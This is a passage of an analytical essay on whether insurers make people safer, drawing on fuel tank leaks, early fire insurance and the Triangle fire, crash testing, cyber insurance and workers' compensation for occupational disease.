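The fuel tank study does not settle whether insurance makes owners more careful than having none. Michigan's privately insured owners became more careful than owners covered by a state fund that charged everyone a flat price regardless of risk, but the study included no uninsured owners. There is still good reason to think that private insurance made owners more careful than no insurance would have. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a large leak. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines fail with such firms because they can escape them by declaring bankruptcy. Insured owners, by contrast, paid for the risk every year through their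 premiums.

The obstacles that Abraham and Schwarcz describe were also weaker for tanks, because the age and material of the tank mattered most and any insurer could check them, as with the factory's sprinklers. Driving habits are much harder for a rival to see. The tracked drivers' insurer kept its data to itself, which let it earn back the discounts it had given. In Jin and Vasserman's model of a rule that would make it share the data, the insurer offered less generous terms for monitoring and fewer drivers accepted, which supports the worry about competition. Their study also compared monitored with unmonitored customers, all of whom had insurance.

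The car insurance laws allow a direct comparison with uninsured people, and there insurance probably did harm. Trout cites a 2019 study of drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes when firms could not otherwise pay for the environmental damage they do. Trout's theory explains the difference. If people would take the right amount of care without insurance, an insurer cannot improve on that. It can make them safer only if something else, such as an inability to pay, had made them careless, and only if it can see what they do. On this view, Abraham and Schwarcz are mostly right about solvent firms and wrong about small polluters whose equipment an insurer can inspect.

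### Which harms the studies counted

Government rules did much to help insurers deal with the slow, hidden pollution from tank leaks, because they made the leaks more likely to be found and claimed for. Federal rules required every tank to have a way of detecting leaks by the end of 1993, and owners had to report a suspected leak within a day. Regulators also had the ground tested whenever an owner removed a tank. A leak under a station therefore had a known source and a known owner, who had a legal duty to clean it up and insurance to pay for it. The solvent in the town's wells had no known source, and no known owner with that duty or insurance. The $400 million saved includes only the cost of cleaning the sites. Yin and his co-authors left out illness from contaminated water because few researchers had measured it.

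The tank and monitoring studies, which found more care, measured leaks and claims, which the insurer pays for. The study of compulsory car insurance measured deaths, and an insurer pays only a small part of the loss from a death. In the states that Jin and Vasserman studied, the law required drivers to carry between $25,000 and $100,000 of liability cover, so an insurer whose customer carries the minimum may owe no more for a death than for a badly broken leg. Chen and colleagues measured the treatment of waste water, and much of the benefit of that treatment goes to people who will never make a claim. This pattern is what one would expect if insurers worked mainly on the losses they pay for. It is only suggestive, however, because the studies are few, come from two countries and differ in many other ways.

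Evidence on diffuse harm is scarce. The Chinese studies come closest, but they measured firms' efforts and violations, not what happened to the people affected. None of the studies described here compares how often insured and uninsured firms cause catastrophes, and such a comparison may be impossible. Suppose an uninsured plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and insurance halves that chance. Over ten years, we would expect one disaster among 100 uninsured plants and half a disaster among 100 insured ones, a difference too small to tell from luck. Accident rates therefore cannot confirm or refute Trout's view that insurers work hardest on catastrophic risks. That view has to rest on insurers' incentives and on case histories.

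## What did fire insurers' rules protect, and what did they leave out?

Fire insurance is one of the longest of those case histories. American fire insurers paid for routine losses and for fires that destroyed whole districts, and they wrote rules on wiring, walls and water mains that many cities made law. They paid for burned property but not for deaths in the buildings.

### From fixing prices to preventing fires

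Some factory owners insured one another. Frances Perkins, who investigated factory fires as a campaigner before becoming US Secretary of Labor, described these "factory mutuals" in interviews published by Columbia University Libraries. New England cotton mills formed them because nearly every mill was in danger of burning. The mills owned the insurers, so they gained from every fire they prevented.

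Stock fire insurers formed their main association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, to agree on premiums and agents' commissions. Brearley (1916) tells its history in *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, for which the board gave him full access to its files. The country's fire losses rose from $29 million in 1864 to $43 million in 1865, while price-cutting weakened the companies. They founded the board in 1866, but the agreement broke down, and the board gave up setting prices about thirteen years later. From 1885, states began to outlaw such agreements.

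Insurers that can raise their prices after a bad year do not strictly need fewer fires. But by 1892 the board's president feared that fast-growing losses would drive investors out of the business. He called it obsolete to accept a building as it stood and charge accordingly. Local associations of insurers now offered much lower premiums in return for safer construction and automatic fire equipment. Brearley attributes the change to "the pressure of outside conditions", not to altruism.

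In the early 1890s, insurers noticed that losses were rising among their most reputable customers, whom they did not suspect of arson. They came to blame the new electrical wiring, and in August 1892 their inspectors met in New York and started work on a national electrical code. Insurers paid to find out how electrical fires started, although they could have excluded those fires from coverage.

*Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) describes the laboratory that came out of this effort. Insurers hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year, two insurers' associations funded his testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895 his staff of three completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 the yearly budget was $300,000. Manufacturers paid the laboratory to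 inspect their products because buyers trusted its label, so insurers did not have to examine every lamp themselves.

The laboratory could approve a lamp but could not make an electrician install it properly, so the insurers needed local governments to enforce the electrical code. They sent out thousands of copies, and 125 cities and towns were enforcing the code by April 1901.

### Inspecting whole cities

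A discount for sprinklers does little to protect an owner from a fire that spreads from a neighbour's warehouse. In February 1904 a fire burned through Baltimore's business district and did $50 million of damage, of which insurers paid about $30 million. Some supposedly fireproof buildings failed. The National Board appointed a Committee of Twenty, whose engineers inspected each city's water supply, fire department, alarms and crowded districts. The board also told the committee to draw up a schedule of insurance rates based on the danger. If a weak water supply raises every premium in town, local business owners have a reason to press the council for new mains.

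In 1905 the board published a model building code. A National Board engineer quoted in *Fire Protection History-Part 118* (Schulte, 2013) called it the first in the country. Any town could copy the code for free, and many adopted it, some with changes.

The committee reported on 55 large cities in May 1906, after spending $183,635 on the work. According to Crawford and Goh, 43 of the inspected cities spent $5 million on their fire defences within eighteen months of its first report. Brearley puts the total at more than $37 million, spent by 42 cities. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of spending, and the larger one comes from a book that the board endorsed. Even the smaller figure is about 27 times what the inspections cost. But Baltimore's fire had frightened city governments too, and neither figure shows how much they would have spent without the inspectors. The clearest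 sign of influence is that St Louis acted on 55% of the committee's suggestions within a year.

San Francisco was not among the cities in Brearley's count. In October 1905 the engineers wrote that it had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". Six months later an earthquake broke the water mains, and fires destroyed 25,000 buildings. Insurers faced about 150,000 claims, and twenty companies suspended business. The board calculated that the disaster had wiped out all the industry's underwriting profit since 1860. Excluding investment income, the industry was left with a net loss of nearly $80 million for the whole period, about 2% of the premiums it had collected.

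These events support Trout's view that insurers work hard on the catastrophes they are exposed to. In 1907 the board spent three-fifths of its budget on the committee that inspected cities. Insurers also bear more of the losses from a catastrophe under property insurance than under liability insurance, because an owner claims from his own insurer and need not prove who started the fire. Each policy has a limit, but after a city-wide fire insurers may have to pay claims on thousands of policies at once.

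Fear of ruin also led insurers to limit how much they insured in any one place. Brearley reports that this protected the insurers, but many cities remained in as much danger as before.

### How much of the fall in fires did insurers cause?

Fire losses did not fall in the first years of prevention. Brearley cites a national commission's finding that, over eighteen years, the population grew by 73% and fire losses by 134%, so losses per person rose by about a third. Buildings and goods had also become more valuable, so the chance of a fire may have risen by less than that, or not at all.

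Fires affected just over 350,000 American homes in 2023, 54% fewer than in 1980. Crawford and Goh credit much of this decline to codes, materials and standards that grew out of the insurers' early work. But the comparison starts 75 years after the model code, and since 1980 households have installed smoke alarms, fewer people smoke, and builders have changed their materials. Asbestos, a fireproofing material builders once relied on, turned out to be deadly. Taxpayers paid for the fire engines and water mains, even where insurers had advised on them.

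A comparison with Europe also suggests that other causes mattered. New York's Factory Investigating Commission (1912) cited federal figures showing that fires cost Americans $2.51 per person in 1907, against 33 cents in the cities of six European countries. The National Board was not the reason for those cities' low losses. The fuel tank study compared Michigan with its neighbours, but Crawford and Goh do not compare places that adopted the insurers' code with places that did not. The case for crediting insurers is strongest for electrical fires, because they recognized that danger early, wrote the code and paid for the tests. They were probably one of several causes of the general decline.

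### A fire in a fireproof building

On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, which made blouses on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building in New York, killed 146 people, almost all of them women in their teens and early twenties (Murray, 2023, *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*). The fire marshal thought a match or cigarette had probably ignited scraps under a cutting table. Firefighters had to chop through doors to reach the fire, and a detective later found a charred piece of a ninth-floor door with its bolt still extended.

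The building survived almost undamaged. The Factory Investigating Commission, which the state set up after the fire, judged it better than hundreds of others in use as factories. It also reported that fire insurance experts assumed a fire would destroy everything on the floor where it started. Fireproof walls and floors were meant to confine the fire to that floor. This limits the losses of an insurer covering goods on ten floors, but it does not help a seamstress on the burning floor. *Fireproof Buildings* (1911), published four days after the fire in The Call, a New York socialist newspaper, predicted that the building's owner and the fire insurer would "lose little, if anything".

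The factory's owners, Isaac Harris and Max Blanck, had insured its contents. They collected $65,000 for damage to their property, according to Columbia University Libraries' online exhibition *Frances Perkins*. Three years later, a few of the bereaved families received $75 each.

The journalist McFarlane (1913), in *The Triangle Fire*, blamed the way insurers did business. He argued that an owner who can buy $100,000 of cover on goods worth $50,000 gains from a fire and has no reason to remove the danger. He did not need to assume arson, since carelessness was enough to cause a fire. An inspector from the New York Board of Fire Underwriters had visited the factory six weeks before the fire. But by McFarlane's account, insurers recognized no duty to remove dangers, only to charge in proportion to them. The National Board's president had called that attitude obsolete nineteen years earlier.

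McFarlane was a campaigner, writing in a magazine that had just run his series on arson. But an industry spokesman later said much the same. In PropertyCasualty360's *Triangle fire reform forged from tragedy 100 years ago* (2011), Mike Barry of the Insurance Information Institute says that insurers in 1911 concentrated on selling more and larger policies, not on reducing risk. This is compatible with the National Board's work on cities, because every insurer gained from better water mains, while a company that refused to over-insure a blouse factory might lose the customer to a rival.

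### Why exits counted for less

Perkins explained the technical reason in the Columbia University Libraries interviews. A fire wall protects property as well as people, but engineers had to treat a limit on the number of workers per floor "only as a life protector". A fire burns as many blouses with 50 people on the floor as with 200. Unlocked doors, wider staircases and fire drills also protect people but not property, so, like the equipment to contain the factory's smoke, none of these measures lowers the fire insurer's expected payments.

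Some precautions, such as installing sprinklers and clearing oily rags off the floor, protect both goods and lives. Perkins recalled that fire insurers gave automatic discounts for some of the measures she and her colleagues wanted for the workers' sake. The gap between protecting property and protecting workers was widest for measures that helped people get out but did nothing to stop the fire.

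State law left much of the same gap. According to the commission, the law limited crowding only by requiring at least 250 cubic feet of air per worker, or 25 square feet of floor under a ten-foot ceiling. A typical loft of 50 by 80 feet could therefore hold 160 people, however narrow its stairs. Where the law did protect workers, officials often failed to enforce it. New York already prohibited factories from locking their doors during working hours, but the fine for a first offence was only $50. Prosecutors charged Harris and Blanck with manslaughter instead, and a jury acquitted them.

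The insurers' engineers understood the danger to workers because the fires that killed workers also burned the goods. Perkins said that the engineers always recommended limiting the number of people on each floor. He also said that they and their colleagues in the National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had helped to found in 1896, taught the reformers how to design safe exits. But the premiums gave owners no reason to act on this knowledge, and landlords, who made their money from crowded lofts, fought the limits bitterly.

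### How safety to life entered the rules

Public anger led to safety rules that insurance premiums had not produced. A citizens' Committee on Safety pressed the state for an investigation, and the resulting commission inspected more than 1,800 workplaces in its first months. Its fire expert, H. F. J. Porter, argued that the number of people on a floor should depend on how many could escape from it, and he persuaded the reformers despite landlords' opposition. In 1913 New York reorganized its labour department and created a board to write detailed factory safety rules.

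The commissioners warned that owners who improved their factories during a scandal tended to relapse once it was over, and they wanted clear laws that officials would enforce. Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries whoever was at fault, added a lasting financial reason to improve safety. Unlike fire insurers, the insurers that covered accidents at work lost money when a worker was hurt. Perkins remembered them as strong supporters of the new measures. They charged employers less for putting guards on machines, and she thought this had greatly reduced accidents. By 1952, she said, injuries from machinery were negligible beside those from falls. This is one participant's memory, and New York law also required the guards, so the improvement cannot be credited to the insurers alone.

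Fire codes changed more slowly. By 1920 the National Fire Protection Association had a Committee on Safety to Life, whose chairman promoted enclosed fire towers as the safest way out of a building, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Fire Escapes*. In 1927 the association published a code for exits, the ancestor of today's Life Safety Code. The National Board drafted life-safety rules for existing buildings, which earlier building codes had not covered, only after the 1946 fires at the LaSalle and Winecoff hotels. Its own engineer said in 1952 that the board did so to satisfy public demand.

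### Crash tests and the people outside the car

Car insurers later built a similar institution, and property insurers did the same for wind and wildfire. In 1959, three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its tests led to federal rules on bumpers and fuel tanks, and it used crash films to show Congress that airbags worked. It has published its own crash-test ratings since 1995. IIHS (2025) reports that in a head-on crash between similar vehicles, the driver of a top-rated model is 46% less likely to die than the driver of a model with the lowest rating. The federal government, which began its own crash-test programme in the late 1970s, also helped make cars safer.

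These ratings measured the danger to people inside the car. The institute did not begin rating how well cars avoid pedestrians until 2019, and the next year it required a good result for its safety awards. By then carmakers were fitting systems that used cameras and radar to detect a person and apply the brakes. Pedestrian deaths rose nearly 80% from their low in 2009 to about 7,300 in 2021, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

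Carmakers responded quickly. The share of models with the best pedestrian rating rose from 21% in 2019 to 54% in 2022, according to *The Pedestrian Problem* (Aylor, 2022), slides from the institute's head of active safety testing. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as the technology spread.

Unlike the fire insurers of 1911, car insurers pay when a customer injures someone outside the car, up to the policy limit. They could have gained from acting on pedestrian safety earlier, since pedestrian claims were 35% lower for Subarus with the company's braking system. A better explanation for the delay may be that ratings work by influencing buyers. IIHS (2023) told the federal regulator that it might be optimistic to expect people to seek protection for strangers as keenly as for their own families. The regulator had used the same reasoning when it proposed requiring pedestrian braking.

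## What happened when insurers set cybersecurity requirements?

Fire insurers could trace fires to bad wiring and write a code for electricians. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in the hope that insurers would do something similar for computer networks. The experts expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts for them and update their requirements every year. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think cyber insurance has done little to make computer systems more secure, and in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* they use this history to warn against relying on insurers for AI safety. Insurers and brokers have since published claims data that look more favourable.

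### From stolen records to ransomware

Cyber insurance dates from the 1990s, but it grew after a new kind of law made it easier to trace stolen data to the company that had lost it. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Customers who had seldom known which shop lost their card numbers now got a letter naming it, and lawyers could combine thousands of small losses into one lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses, six times the cost of notifying the victims.

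Companies bought insurance to pay these bills. Global cyber premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Insurers also widened cover to include the policyholder's own losses, including those from ransomware, software that attackers use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key.

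A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled premiums for many customers (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Insurers also became stricter about security. They commonly require multi-factor authentication, where users give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. They also commonly require endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. By 2023, companies needed certain controls to get cover at all, according to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report from the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Pain and Romanosky give the example of Allianz refusing to insure an airport with weak backups and no multi-factor authentication for staff who logged in remotely.

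### Why insurers knew so little

Insurers had chosen these controls with little evidence. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, and most kept quiet about the rest to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones because, unlike fires, attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. The shortage of data persisted, according to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025).

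Insurers might still have learned from their own customers' claims, but lawyers often made that difficult. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. After a breach, a lawyer usually hires and supervises the technical investigators. Their findings may then count as part of the lawyer's advice, which legal privilege lets the client keep out of court. In 2020, however, a judge ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to people suing the bank.

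Many lawyers decided it was safest to have no written report. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to do this. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely, and one told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because a client that ignored one would look negligent after a second attack.

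Insurers therefore almost never received written findings. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them photograph the screen. One underwriter, who had rewritten an insurer's approach to ransomware after the losses of 2020, admitted that the new approach came from personal understanding and "not from real data". The few reports that lawyers commissioned were unrepresentative, because lawyers preferred to document attacks on companies with good defences.

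Insurers accepted this partly because they also pay when a customer's victims sue. A report that would help prevent the next attack could cost them money in the current lawsuit. Some also feared that customers would leave if they demanded more. This is an example of the gap Trout describes between reducing liability and reducing harm, and here the effort to limit liability also destroyed information that insurers needed to limit harm. By the time the interviews ended in 2022, one insurer had drafted a clause requiring customers to share investigators' reports. But lawyers still have reason to avoid such reports, because some courts are sceptical of claims that they are privileged, as *Privilege Under Pressure*, a 2025 guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns.

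### Questionnaires and prices

Insurers judge applicants mainly through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts, and an attacker may need only one of them. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers base the price on a company's revenue and industry because they cannot measure security well. Two hospitals of the same size would then pay about the same, even if one had spent far more on protecting its network.

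Competition makes closer checks difficult. Brokers and customers want a quick, unintrusive assessment, and an insurer that asks for more may lose the customer to one that does not.

Checking small firms closely can also cost insurers more than it saves. In 2025, about 1.54% of the customers of the insurer Coalition made a claim, and the average claim was $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). That comes to roughly $1,800 per customer a year. If a specialist charged $5,000 to test one customer's network by hand, the test would cost nearly three times as much as those claims. A precaution that cut claims by 10% would save the insurer about $180 per customer, too little to fund a discount that would persuade a customer to buy new security software. Insurers now run many automated scans, which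 are cheaper, but a scan from outside a network cannot show how everything inside it is set up.

Pain and Romanosky are much more optimistic about cyber insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff, but they agree that insurers struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones and that policy terms do not always reward better security. They cite a survey in which 32.5% of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their own policies.

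Even without adjusting the price, an insurer can influence security by refusing to cover companies that lack basic controls. This gives companies a strong reason to meet the minimum but little reason to exceed it. Whether it reduces losses depends on insurers choosing the right controls and customers maintaining them.

### Evidence that the requirements work

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compared what the broker's customers said about their security with their later claims. Each extra 25% of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to be breached than those with weaker versions. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one.

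A rehearsal does not keep an intruder out, so the 13% probably reflects other good habits of companies that hold rehearsals, and Marsh itself suggests that planning goes along with stronger controls. The same problem may inflate the other two figures. The result for multi-factor authentication also supports Schwarcz and Wolff, because a questionnaire that asks only whether a company uses it would miss the difference. According to the *Cyber Claims Study* from NetDiligence, a cyber risk company, a panel of investigators and law enforcement officials that advises the company was still warning about weak versions of multi-factor authentication in early 2026.

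Coalition's data cover more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Between 2024 and 2025, its average claim fell by 19% while the share of customers making a claim rose by 3%, so its claims cost per customer fell by about 17%. Coalition credits better security and quicker responses. That may be right, but customers did not have fewer incidents, and a single year's change could also reflect changes in attackers' behavior.

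Another insurer, At-Bay, studied attacks by a ransomware gang called Akira. Every victim that stopped the gang from encrypting its files had specialists monitoring its network day and night, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. This makes sense because two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends. The evidence would be stronger with a count of monitored companies whose files Akira did encrypt.

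The most ambitious claim comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance that compares insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they spend on claims. In regulators' data on the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the best quarter had an average loss ratio of 29% over eight years, well below the market's. The proposal argues that accurate pricing alone cannot explain so wide a gap, and that required controls and safety advice must also be having an effect. But those five groups were picked for their good results, so part of their advantage may be luck. Insurers can also lower their losses by choosing safer customers, as the insurer that tracked drivers did, without preventing any attacks.

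Surveys give more direct evidence of whether insurance changes what companies do. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of firms said they had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells security products, so it could benefit from such spending.

None of these studies compared similar insured and uninsured companies, as economists studying fuel tanks compared Michigan with its neighbours. Still, it seems likely that insurers led more companies to adopt some basic controls after 2020 and that these reduced the damage from ordinary attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff's harshest judgement fits the years before 2020 better than the years since. Their evidence that insurers cannot easily check or reward anything beyond the basics is more persuasive.

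### Ransoms that pay for the next attack

Even an insurer that protects its own customers well can make matters worse for others when it pays a ransom. Suppose a company would lose $3 million while it rebuilt its systems, and the attackers will accept $1 million for the decryption key. Paying saves the insurer $2 million. The attackers can spend the money on tools and staff for further attacks, but the insurer covers the resulting losses only if the next victims are its customers. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, so most victims of that size are uninsured.

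*Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020) extends the idea of moral hazard to outsiders who cause losses because insurance will pay for them. Its best example is kidnap insurance. Kidnappers who know that a family is insured can expect a larger ransom. Italy and Colombia banned such policies, and kidnappings tend to fall after bans, although Siegelman and Parchomovsky acknowledge that this evidence is weak by the standards of social science. A deductible does not discourage kidnappers or hackers, because they do not pay it.

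For the same reason, *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), a mathematical study of attackers' incentives, concludes that cyber insurance does nothing to solve the overall problem of ransomware. That goes too far, because an insurer that requires good backups makes it easier for customers to refuse to pay, which helps future victims too. Insurers also have a reason to bargain ransoms down. The smaller companies in NetDiligence's claims data faced average demands of $3.1 million in 2024 and paid $1.0 million on average, down from a peak of $1.8 million in 2021. However, NetDiligence studied insurance claims, so we can't tell from its figures whether uninsured victims would have paid less, or less often.

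### Spies and shared suppliers

Spying can do great harm without leading to large insurance claims. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to widely used network software and spied on American agencies and companies. Trout describes the losses as largely uninsured. Insurers usually pay for interrupted business and legal costs, not for the value of stolen secrets, and a spy who wants to stay hidden has no reason to interrupt business.

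Failures at shared suppliers lead to claims that customers can do little to prevent. Pain and Romanosky report that 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024 came through outside technology companies, up from 10.9% in 2020. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by cause, and linked more than 5,000 of them to just over 150 shared events. One was the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for a large part of the American health system. A clinic that met all its cyber insurer's requirements could still have been unable to bill its patients' health insurers.

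In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost over $500 million. Parametrix, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It estimated that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because of large deductibles and low policy limits.

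The failed product was endpoint detection software, which insurers had been urging customers to install. The software also stops attacks, so the failure does not make the advice bad. But if insurers push thousands of customers towards a few suppliers, they reduce each customer's risk and increase the chance that many will fail together. In theory, an insurer that covered both a supplier and its customers could reward the supplier for protecting them all. Pain and Romanosky say no such contract has yet reached the market.

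### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers also worry about attacks by governments. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government.

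In a decision published in January 2022, a New Jersey judge ruled for Merck. He reasoned that the exclusion applied to traditional warfare, and that insurers had not changed its wording even though they knew governments were carrying out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

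Insurers responded by writing clearer exclusions. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its members that from the end of March 2023 their separate cyber policies had to exclude at least the state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the insurer and the customer would decide whether a government was responsible, which is often hard to prove.

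The change matters for safety because private companies could have limited the damage from NotPetya. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had fixed one of the main flaws the program used, and companies that had installed the fix and separated their networks were harder to infect. Insurers still have a reason to demand such measures, which also stop ordinary criminals. They have much less reason to pay for precautions that would matter mainly in an excluded attack, such as training a power company's staff to run the grid by hand for weeks.

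Cyber insurance is a difficult case for Trout's view that insurers work hardest on the catastrophes they are exposed to. Schwarcz and Wolff find that many insurers exclude attacks by governments or on critical infrastructure, and strictly limit how much cyber cover they sell. Insurers reduced their own exposure more clearly than they reduced the danger. The exclusions leave an opening for specialist insurers. In July 2026, the Lloyd's insurer Antares backed a policy that expressly covers cyber war for operators of American critical infrastructure (Recamara 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*).

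### What Washington has left undecided

Insurers have at times asked the US government for a backstop that would pay cyber losses too large for them. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, argued in September 2026 that private companies by definition cannot cover an extreme accumulation of cyber claims (Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*). The government has not said clearly which attacks it would cover or what it would ask of insurers in return.

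The nearest thing to a cyber backstop is the federal programme for terrorism losses, which has never paid a claim. The Treasury tested the programme against a hypothetical attack on data centres in Virginia that would cause $14.6 billion of insured losses. About 88% of those losses fell in a category of insurance that the programme was not designed to handle (Recamara, 2026, *TRIA has never paid a claim*). Insurers' own exclusions for cyberterrorism could leave further gaps (Snape, 2026, *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*). By July 2026, the Treasury was reconsidering whether the programme could adequately cover catastrophic attacks by governments. In September, a congressional committee voted unanimously to renew it, but Recamara (2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*) reported that the question of cyberattacks was still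 unresolved.

Congress has gone further to address the shortage of data. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require organisations that run essential services to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for completing them. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rules take effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

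Schwarcz and Wolff think that this reporting should have started twenty years ago, and that if it had, insurers would now know much better which precautions work. The reports will go to CISA and not to insurers, so the benefit to insurers will depend on how much the agency publishes. In their earlier study with Woods, they also proposed a remedy for the secrecy of investigations. Investigators' work would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, and in exchange companies would have to disclose specified evidence about how an attack happened.

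## What happens to harms that arrive late or are spread thin?

A company that loses its files to ransomware finds out within days, but a worker who breathes asbestos dust may feel well for thirty years. By the time he falls ill, he may have retired and the factory may have closed. Workers' compensation insurance covers both accidents and diseases, so it allows a fair comparison of how insurers treat prompt and late harms.

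### Premiums and accidents

Workers covered by workers' compensation generally give up the right to sue their employer. Insurers tie the premiums of all but the smallest firms to their past claims. In California, premiums depend on three years of claims, usually ending a year before the policy starts. A worker's fall in 2021 therefore affects the premiums for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, followed about 14,800 Californian employers whose claims record had just gone from better to worse than their industry's average, which raises the premium. These firms cut their claims by 3% more than 226,000 other employers did in the first year, and by 8% more by the third. Their claims for injuries that kept people off work fell by 11% more. The effect was largest in construction, where some clients refuse bids from contractors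 with a bad record, and smallest among firms with small payrolls. Firms usually improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so the researchers measured the change from the year after it.

The researchers work for the bureau that calculates these ratings, and the bureau has an interest in the result. But *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) also found moderate evidence that tying premiums to claims is associated with fewer injuries.

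Most of this evidence is claims data, and an employer can reduce claims without reducing injuries. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, studied 21,558 firms in Ontario, which strengthened the link between claims and premiums in 2004. Claims fell, but the pattern suggested that some firms were managing claims and costs. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that Ontario firms with more money at stake had more denied claims and more claims that reopened after the employer's financial responsibility had ended, neither of which better safety would explain.

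The same article compares two ways of adjusting premiums. Ontario applied large rebates and surcharges at the end of each year, while British Columbia changed its rates gradually, based on a longer record. Claims fell faster and further in Ontario, but the improvement lasted longer in British Columbia. Emile Tompa, who led the study, worried that firms might not invest in safety if the reward took years to arrive, and for many diseases it would take decades.

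### Deaths from disease

Workers' compensation pays for very few deaths from occupational disease. Leigh and Robbins (2004), in *Occupational Disease and Workers' Compensation*, estimated how many Americans died of such diseases in 1999 and compared that with the number of deaths that insurers and employers paid for. They extrapolated the number of paid deaths from 15 states with 36% of the population.

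| Disease | Estimated deaths caused by work | Estimated deaths compensated | Share compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 43,700 | fewer than 150 | 0.3% |
| Chronic lung disease | 12,400 | 43 | 0.4% |
| Heart and circulatory disease, ages 25 to 64 | 8,200 | 376 | 5% |
| Asbestosis | 449 | 175 | 39% |
| Silicosis | 102 | 3 | 3% |
| All occupational disease | 67,100 | 736 | 1.1% |

Insurers paid mostly for diseases that show up at work. Records from 16 states listed 12,378 claims for hernias and 52 for cancer.

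The number of deaths caused by work is uncertain. Leigh and Robbins assumed that work causes 8% of cancer deaths, while a well-known 1981 estimate was 4%. At 4%, the total would be about 22,000 cancer deaths, and workers' compensation would still have paid for fewer than one in a hundred. The figures leave out money that some families won by suing manufacturers.

The method behind the estimates helps to explain why so few families collect. Epidemiologists start with P, the share of people exposed to a hazard, and R, the number of times likelier an exposed person is to fall ill. The share of all cases that the hazard causes is then:

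P(R − 1) / (1 + P(R − 1))

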